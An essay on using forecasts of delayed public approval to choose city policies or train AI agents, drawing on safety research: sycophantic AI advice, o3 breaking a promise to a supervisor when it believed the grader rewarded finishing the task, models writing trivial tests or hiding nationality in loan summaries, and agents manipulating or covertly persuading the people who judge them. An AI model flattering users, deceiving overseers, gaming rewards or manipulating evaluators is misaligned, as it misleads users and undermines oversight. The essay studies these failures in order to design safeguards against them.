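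The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI that did one or the other. Those whose AI endorsed them rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than the others did, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Across the experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again.

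Warning people that a reply came from an AI doesn't seem to help much, since it lowered their trust in the reply but not the reply's effect on them. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants also rated the flattering and critical AIs as equally objective. The flattery was often in neutral-sounding language. One model told someone who had pretended to their girlfriend that they were unemployed for two years that the pretense seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

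The size of the harm is less certain in the live conversations than in the imagined disputes, because nobody established who had been in the wrong. The experiments also had no neutral AI for comparison, so some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. They collected ratings only straight after the advice. People might regret the advice later, but the experiments suggest why many wouldn't. Someone who is sure they were right and never apologises is less likely to hear the other person's side, and the flattering replies also mentioned that side less often. A forecaster trained only on the verdicts of people who received the advice would miss harm to the people they had argued with, however much later those verdicts were collected.

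### Models that follow the grader

A forecaster's mistakes become more serious when an agent learns to pursue the forecaster's score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research tested for this behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically, just as the benefit and appearance models do in training.

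To separate them, the researchers changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described only what the grader and the leaders wanted, not how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

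The documents had to give the grader and the leaders opposing preferences. In earlier trials they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that followed the grader's preference might have been trying to please its users.

In the main honesty test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run, before any safety training.

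| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks very honest if it believes the grader wants honesty, and very dishonest if it doesn't. The gap between the columns grew from 16 points to 78 during training, and it also grew in a second test where models could falsify reports to regulators. The late version sided with the grader more than the early one did on harmless questions of coding style, but its choices between users, company leaders and an invented European law changed comparatively little. This suggests that training increased the grader's influence in particular.

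Models trained to cheat on coding tests showed a similar pattern. An open-weight OpenAI model shifted its coding style towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points before the training and 86 points after. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

If a city trained an agent on predicted verdicts, the forecaster would be its grader. An agent like o3 late in training might lay the polluting road surface, knowing that residents would object if they knew, because the forecaster predicts that they won't find out. This is an extrapolation, since the increase over training comes from a single run, the tasks were mostly short programming tasks, and the study didn't involve forecasting public opinion. Højmark and colleagues also needed many attempts to make the method reliable, so a new model that shows no reward-seeking might have none, or might not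 have absorbed the documents.

### Checks for learned mistakes

Developers can start by testing the model on past policies that evaluators are known to have misjudged. These should include harmful policies that people liked, such as the Cambridge-Somerville programme, and useful ones that they failed to reward, such as preparing for floods. The developers ask the model what people thought of each policy and whether it did good. A good forecaster should predict people's opinions correctly, even when those opinions were mistaken. If the model's two answers always match, it is a human simulator, and the developers shouldn't present its forecasts as estimates of benefit. Obscure cases, or ones that researchers uncovered after the model's training ended, make the best test, because the model is less likely to recall the answers.

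Matched pairs make a sharper test. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to the diamond problem, discusses a proposal based on two worlds with identical camera footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both. For the road surface, developers could describe two towns whose residents know the same things, and add a technical file showing that the pollutant can pass through the soil in only one of them. If neither town will ever test its wells, the predicted verdicts should match, but the estimated benefit should be lower for the town where the pollutant can get through. A difference in either direction isn't enough, because a model could produce one by reacting to something irrelevant.

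The reverse test keeps the pollution fixed and changes only whether residents will hear about it. This should change the predicted verdict but not the estimate of benefit. Developers can run the test with little effort by editing the prompt, but Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised such a set-up as a test and gave the answer the testers seemed to want. Their method of training two copies on different documents takes more work but is harder for a model to recognise as a test.

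All of these tests need someone to find out what policies did. The city should audit a random sample of policies, including popular ones, because complaints won't lead auditors to harm that nobody has noticed. Where it can, it should also randomly choose which districts get a policy first and record the choices. Even if 100 random audits of approved policies find no hidden harm, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. Auditors also find only the kinds of harm they measure.

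Audit results also let pollsters compare people's verdicts with and without better information, by showing the results to a random half of respondents. If 70 per cent of the uninformed half approve of the road surface and 40 per cent of the informed half do, a forecast of 68 per cent was accurate about public opinion but 28 points too high for informed opinion. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, the same kind of comparison revealed a problem with a chatbot whose early ratings had looked fine. A small gap is harder to interpret because residents may not have believed the auditors, so pollsters should also ask whether they did.

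With enough of these split polls, developers can forecast both informed and ordinary verdicts on every new proposal. If the forecasts for the next road surface are 45 per cent approval from informed respondents and 70 per cent from ordinary ones, the city should test the wells before laying any more.

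## Using the forecasts to choose policies or train agents

A council that has drafted a driving charge can use a forecaster to predict what residents will think of it in ten years, and weigh the prediction alongside the traffic model and the budget. It can also use the forecaster to score 100 proposals and adopt the highest-scoring one, or train an agent to write proposals, with the forecast as its reward.

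A forecaster that is good enough for advice can be unsafe to use as a reward. When councillors take its advice but pick a plan for their own reasons, an unbiased forecast is as likely to be too low as too high. If they rank plans by forecast instead, a plan may come top because the forecaster overrates it. An agent trained on the forecasts writes thousands of plans, and every update makes it more likely to write the kind that the forecaster overrates.

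### Why the top forecast is too high

Suppose the 100 proposals would win 50 per cent approval on average after ten years, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The forecaster's errors average zero, and they also have a standard deviation of 10. The forecasts therefore vary more than true approval does, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. The highest of 100 values on a bell curve is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the top forecast will be about

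50 + 2.5 × 14.1 ≈ 85 per cent

Half of the variance in the forecasts comes from error, so on average only half of that 35-point lead is real. The winning proposal's true approval is about 68 per cent. That is far better than the 50 per cent the council would get by choosing at random, but 17 points less than forecast.

Statisticians correct for this by shrinking each forecast towards the average:

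adjusted forecast = average + k × (forecast − average)

k = variance of true approval ÷ (variance of true approval + variance of errors)

Here k is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5, so the forecast of 85 becomes 67.5. If k is the same for every proposal, shrinking corrects the council's expectations without changing how the proposals rank. The ranking can change when forecasts are more accurate for some kinds of policy than for others. Suppose the forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points on parking schemes, where it has many past verdicts, and 20 points on a novel scheme to auction road space. A forecast of 78 for the parking scheme shrinks to 72, while a forecast of 90 for the auction shrinks to 58.

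Developers can calculate k only from past errors, and for an unfamiliar policy there are none. If they use 0.5 out of habit, a forecast of 85 for the auction becomes 67.5. But if the errors have a standard deviation of 20 and road auctions average only 35 per cent approval, the correct figure is 35 + 0.2 × 50 = 45. The developers would then expect about two-thirds of residents to approve of a plan that most would reject. Unfamiliar plans are also more likely to reach the top of the list, because their larger errors produce more very high forecasts.

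Averaging several forecasters' predictions reduces the errors they don't share. If four forecasters have independent errors of 10 points, the average of their predictions will typically be off by only 5. But if all four learned from residents who never test their wells, they will all overrate a road surface that pollutes groundwater. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about reward models, that combining them reduces the exploitation of their errors but doesn't end it.

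Searching through more proposals can help. With 1,000 proposals instead of 100, the top forecast rises to about 96 per cent and the winner's true approval to about 73 per cent, so the council gets a more popular plan, though one that falls further short of its forecast. This assumes that the forecast errors follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that the forecaster badly overrates 1 plan in 500, perhaps because the plan lists every feature of past popular schemes without funding any of them. The forecast for such a plan is 99 per cent approval, but its actual approval turns out to be 20 per cent. A list of 100 plans has an 18 per cent chance of containing such a plan, while a list of 1,000 has an 86 per cent chance, and the plan will usually rank first.

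Something similar happens in RLHF. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) cites research in which developers trained systems against an imperfect reward model and scored them with a better one. Their scores from the better model rose at first, then fell as training continued. An agent trained on approval forecasts could follow the same pattern, and the city wouldn't see the decline until it had people's verdicts ten years later.

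### When a forecast changes the verdict

A published forecast can affect the verdict it predicts. Some residents may go along with what they expect their neighbours to think. Opponents may organise or give up after reading that 60 per cent of people are expected to approve of the charge.

Suppose publishing a forecast of f per cent leads to approval of 30 + 0.4f per cent. If the forecaster publishes 40, approval will be 46. Only a forecast of 50 would be accurate, because 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 50. Developers could find that forecast if they knew how much approval changes with the published number (the 0.4), which they could estimate by publishing forecasts in some randomly chosen towns and withholding them in others.

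The Brier score rewards honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the result. The problem is harder when several different forecasts would each be accurate if published. Say a published forecast of a 60 per cent chance of majority approval leaves the charge with exactly that chance, while a published forecast of 5 per cent scares off its political backers and so reduces the chance to 5 per cent. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first forecast and 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 for the second. Training on published forecasts would therefore favour the second, which leaves the charge with little chance of majority approval.

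Old polls avoid the problem of forecasts influencing the results they predict, because a forecast made in 2027 can't have affected a vote in 2006. For new policies, developers can limit training to polls whose forecasts were kept from the public until the poll was taken. Councillors who have read the forecast might still affect the result, because they could respond to a prediction of low approval by improving the buses or by buying advertisements.

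### Agents that change the evaluators

An agent has more ways than a published number to change what residents think. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. In their model, which they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person's preferences are part of what the agent's actions can change. It has five parts:

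- the possible states of the world, s
- the possible states of the person's mind, θ, including preferences, beliefs and moods
- the actions the agent can take, a
- a rule giving the chance of each next s and next θ, given the current s, θ and a
- a reward function R_θ for each state of mind, which scores what the agent does

The same person can therefore give the same action different scores at different times. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he is or returns him to his original views.

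| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

If Bob scores each step as he feels at the time, showing him conspiracy theories three times gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so influencing Bob gives the agent a higher score only if there are at least three steps. If only Bob's final opinion counts, influencing him gives a higher score even in a single step, because once converted he scores that step at 100 in hindsight.

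Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an agent could pursue when preferences change. The table shows how each would affect Bob, who starts with his original views.

| What the agent maximises | Effect on Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at each step, by his preferences at that step | Converts him, given three steps | Often rewards influence |
| Approval by his final preferences | Converts him | Ignores every earlier objection |
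| Approval by his initial preferences | Leaves him alone | Can lock in old views |
| Approval by the preferences he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Can't help him improve on those preferences |
| Approval at each step, with no effect on his preferences allowed | Leaves him alone | Often permits almost nothing |
| Approval of the next step only | Leaves him alone | Misses long-term costs |
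| Approval by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Only what every possible Bob rates at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

They conclude that all eight either lead to undesirable influence in some cases or are too cautious to be useful. Rewarding an agent for approval in year ten is close to the second row, because the residents judge in year ten, after the agent has had ten years to influence them.

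Serving initial preferences can also lead an agent to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet, then keeps him working as one even though he is miserable.

No one can tell good influence from bad by the scores alone. An AI trainer might nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She objects to the nudge while tired but is glad of it once energised, and her scores are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, yet no formula that uses only the scores can treat the two cases differently. A city has the same difficulty if approval of its driving charge rises from 35 to 60 per cent. The polls would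 look the same whether residents had enjoyed the quieter streets or an agent had filled their newsfeeds with flattering stories about the charge.

A longer verdict schedule can give an agent more reason to influence people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which a person's preferences can switch once and never switch back. If the agent can keep the person more satisfied on average after the switch than before it, causing the switch is always the best strategy over a long enough period. Prometheus's schedule, with verdicts a century apart, gives an agent plenty of time to make up for unpopular early steps. Long schedules can also discourage some bad influence, such as clickbait that wins a website attention today but loses its readers' trust later. These small invented examples show that such incentives can exist, but not how often real agents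 would act on them.

### Whose verdict, and from which date

A council that combines the forecasts for several dates would usually take a weighted average:

score = w₁ × approval at one month + w₂ × approval at one year + w₃ × approval at ten years

Suppose a driving charge is forecast to have 35, 50 and 60 per cent approval at three successive dates, and a rival plan 60, 50 and 35 per cent. If the council weights the dates 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the charge scores 42 and the rival plan 54.5. If it swaps the first and last weights, the scores swap too. Even with perfect forecasts, the council would still have to decide how much weight to give the approval of this year's residents relative to that of residents in 2037.

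Parfit doubted that anyone could make this choice from a timeless standpoint, because people always evaluate from some particular moment. As Carroll and colleagues summarise him, he examined a "present-aim theory", under which it is rational to act on your current aims, and a "self-interest theory", under which you should do what will be best for you in the long run, even if you don't currently want it. Under the present-aim theory, the council should count today's verdict. The self-interest theory seems to favour later verdicts, but it doesn't establish whether preferences in year ten are a good guide to what is best, particularly if someone has been working to change them. Either theory is harder to apply to a city than to an individual, because many of the people who answer in year ten will be newcomers.

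Carroll and colleagues also describe a debate about nudges, small changes governments make to steer people's choices. Laurie Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person might also judge themselves better off, and proposes that people should agree to the nudge both before and after it. Pettigrew's test would protect Bob, but it would also have stopped Stockholm's congestion charge, which most people opposed at first and later came to support.

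A better approach is to treat late verdicts as useful evidence about what living with a policy is like, and let today's residents decide which ways of changing their minds they accept. They might agree to a seven-month trial followed by a vote but refuse a plan that spends the toll revenue on favourable press coverage. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't directly represent preferences about how one's own preferences change, so an agent built on it would need the residents' limits as separate rules. Polling the people who lived in the city when the policy was adopted also stops an agent from raising approval by driving opponents out.

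### How far covert persuasion moves opinion

The danger from an agent that changes its evaluators' views depends partly on how easily AI can change minds. It can do so quite easily in conversations designed to persuade. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But someone has to start such a conversation, and a manipulative agent would try to avoid notice.

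Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and image tools and recruited registered voters from three American states. After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups for eight more weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

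| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The estimated shift was 1 point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift could easily be zero. Part of the reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested questions to encourage it. But more exposure didn't obviously help. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

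People who used the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

This is reassuring, because a city's agent that slipped praise for the driving charge into answers about recipes and homework would probably achieve very little and might annoy people. But the chatbot followed a restrained written instruction, and nobody had trained it to get better at shifting opinion, whereas an agent rewarded for approval would get that training. The chatbot could also only talk, while an agent that runs a policy can hand out rebates or delay a price rise until after a poll. Eight weeks is also short compared with ten years, although weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect was building up.

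Timing may matter more than persistence. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening in the day before the final survey, the shift was 0.099 standard deviations, compared with 0.059 for openings in the last week. Velez and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, because people's own behaviour determined who had an opening. If persuasion fades within days, an agent that has the polling date would concentrate its persuasion just before the poll. Before the policy starts, pollsters can draw the exact date at random from an agreed month and keep it secret.

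### MONA

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed removing the agent's reason to plan such things at all. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine "myopic optimization" with "non-myopic approval". An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses the action that maximises

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

while a MONA agent chooses the action that maximises

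reward now + overseer's approval of this action

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made before the results are in. The agent can still carry out long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer. If a step would help only through a trick the overseer doesn't understand, it gets no extra approval, so training doesn't reinforce it.

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could earn more reward by controlling it. In their diagrams, arrows of cause and effect connect the decision, the states of the world and the rewards. The incentive exists if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the thing, to a reward the agent is trying to maximise. Such paths run through every later state and reward for an ordinary agent, but only through the current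 state, the immediate reward and the approval for a MONA agent. A MONA agent setting this month's toll would therefore gain nothing by influencing the residents of 2037, though it would still gain by misleading the overseer who approves the toll today.

In one experiment, a Gemini model had to write ten tests for a programming problem, then write code that passed them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on thorough tests that it hadn't seen. MONA used the same scores but gave the test-writing step no credit for the code's later success. The model trained this way earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.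 It also tried trivial tests during training, but earned no extra reward at the test-writing step for doing so.

MONA can't prevent cheating that fits inside a single step. In the same experiment, a model could still write code that simply listed the expected answers. This seriously limits MONA's use in policy-making, because an agent that writes an 80-page plan in one go takes only one step, so MONA can't prevent manipulation within the plan. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate. For a driving charge, that could mean approving the price, the exemptions, the publicity and the use of the revenue separately.

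### Why late approval and MONA conflict

Another of their experiments shows a risk of using late verdicts. A model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers had designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its summaries by describing the same finances more doubtfully for some applicants. MONA prevented this.

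The researchers then changed how they calculated approval. They gave each summary to a frozen model, had it decide on the loan, and based approval on whether that decision was correct. The cheating came back even though the agent had no future rewards to plan for, because it learned that a gloomy or cheerful tone led the frozen model to the profitable answer. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out.

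Late verdicts are worth waiting for because they depend on what happened, and MONA is designed not to use that information. It also misses plans that look bad in advance but turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Similarly, an overseer who shared the views of most people in Stockholm in 2005 would have rated the congestion charge poorly.

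A good forecaster doesn't remove the conflict. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent would do as well as an ideal ordinary agent if the overseer's approval perfectly measured how much reward each action could lead to. But a perfect estimate of a faulty reward includes its faults. They give the example of an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market. In the loan task, traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and say nothing about the cheating. Likewise, an accurate forecaster of ten-year approval will give a plan for a driving charge a higher score if the plan includes a secret press campaign that will work.

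### Possible compromises

Developers could train the forecaster on verdicts about other policies, all drafted and run by people, and freeze it before training the agent. The agent then gets its reward for a plan on the day it writes the plan, so nothing it does to residents afterwards can change that reward. This is much safer than rewarding the agent according to the real ten-year poll. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that rewarding only the final result leaves every step in between unconstrained. But the loan experiment shows that an agent can still exploit a frozen model. The agent can also keep testing the forecaster until it finds plans that fool it. And if developers later retrain the forecaster on policies the agent wrote, any influence the agent had on residents becomes part of the training labels.

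Another option is to separate predicting consequences from judging them. Developers use late data to train a model that forecasts traffic, prices and groundwater pollution, and a panel of today's residents decides whether those consequences are worth having. Nobody asks people how they feel in year ten, so the agent gains nothing by changing their feelings. This option resembles the simulated hindsight of Liang and colleagues, but it estimates consequences from real records. Its weakness is that accurate traffic forecasts would have explained little of the later rise in support in Stockholm. The panel could also see the forecast of late approval, with the reasons for it, and decide how much weight to give it. Late verdicts would then inform the overseer's approval without automatically becoming the reward. Showing the panel both forecasts seems the most promising compromise, provided that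 its members also learn about any publicity the plan pays for.

A panel can't judge thousands of plans during training, so developers would need a model that imitates the panel's approval. Heath tested learned approval in 2026, in the simplest of the MONA environments. An agent on a small grid has to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, but it can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and scoring twice. Results files released with the original research show that an ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time, while a MONA agent with perfect approval never cheated and did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple models trained on examples of intended and cheating behaviour. The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time.

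That is weak evidence for safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Heath trained the agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original research, and ran most versions only once. With longer training, the agents might have learned to do the task or to cheat. It would take few resources to run the experiment for longer and to add a version in which approval comes from a frozen forecaster of later verdicts.

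The council can also rely less on the forecaster by choosing at random from the ten plans with the highest forecasts out of 100, instead of always adopting the top one. In the example with bell-curve errors, this lowers average true approval by about 6 points, from 68 per cent to about 62. In return, a plan whose forecast is far too high has a 1 in 10 chance of adoption instead of being almost certain to win. Researchers call this approach quantilization, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that it is hard to know how large the shortlist should be or which plans should be on the original list. If an agent wrote all 100 plans after long training on the same forecaster, the whole shortlist might share one flaw, and choosing at random would not help. The council should therefore include plans written by people who have never seen the forecaster's scores.
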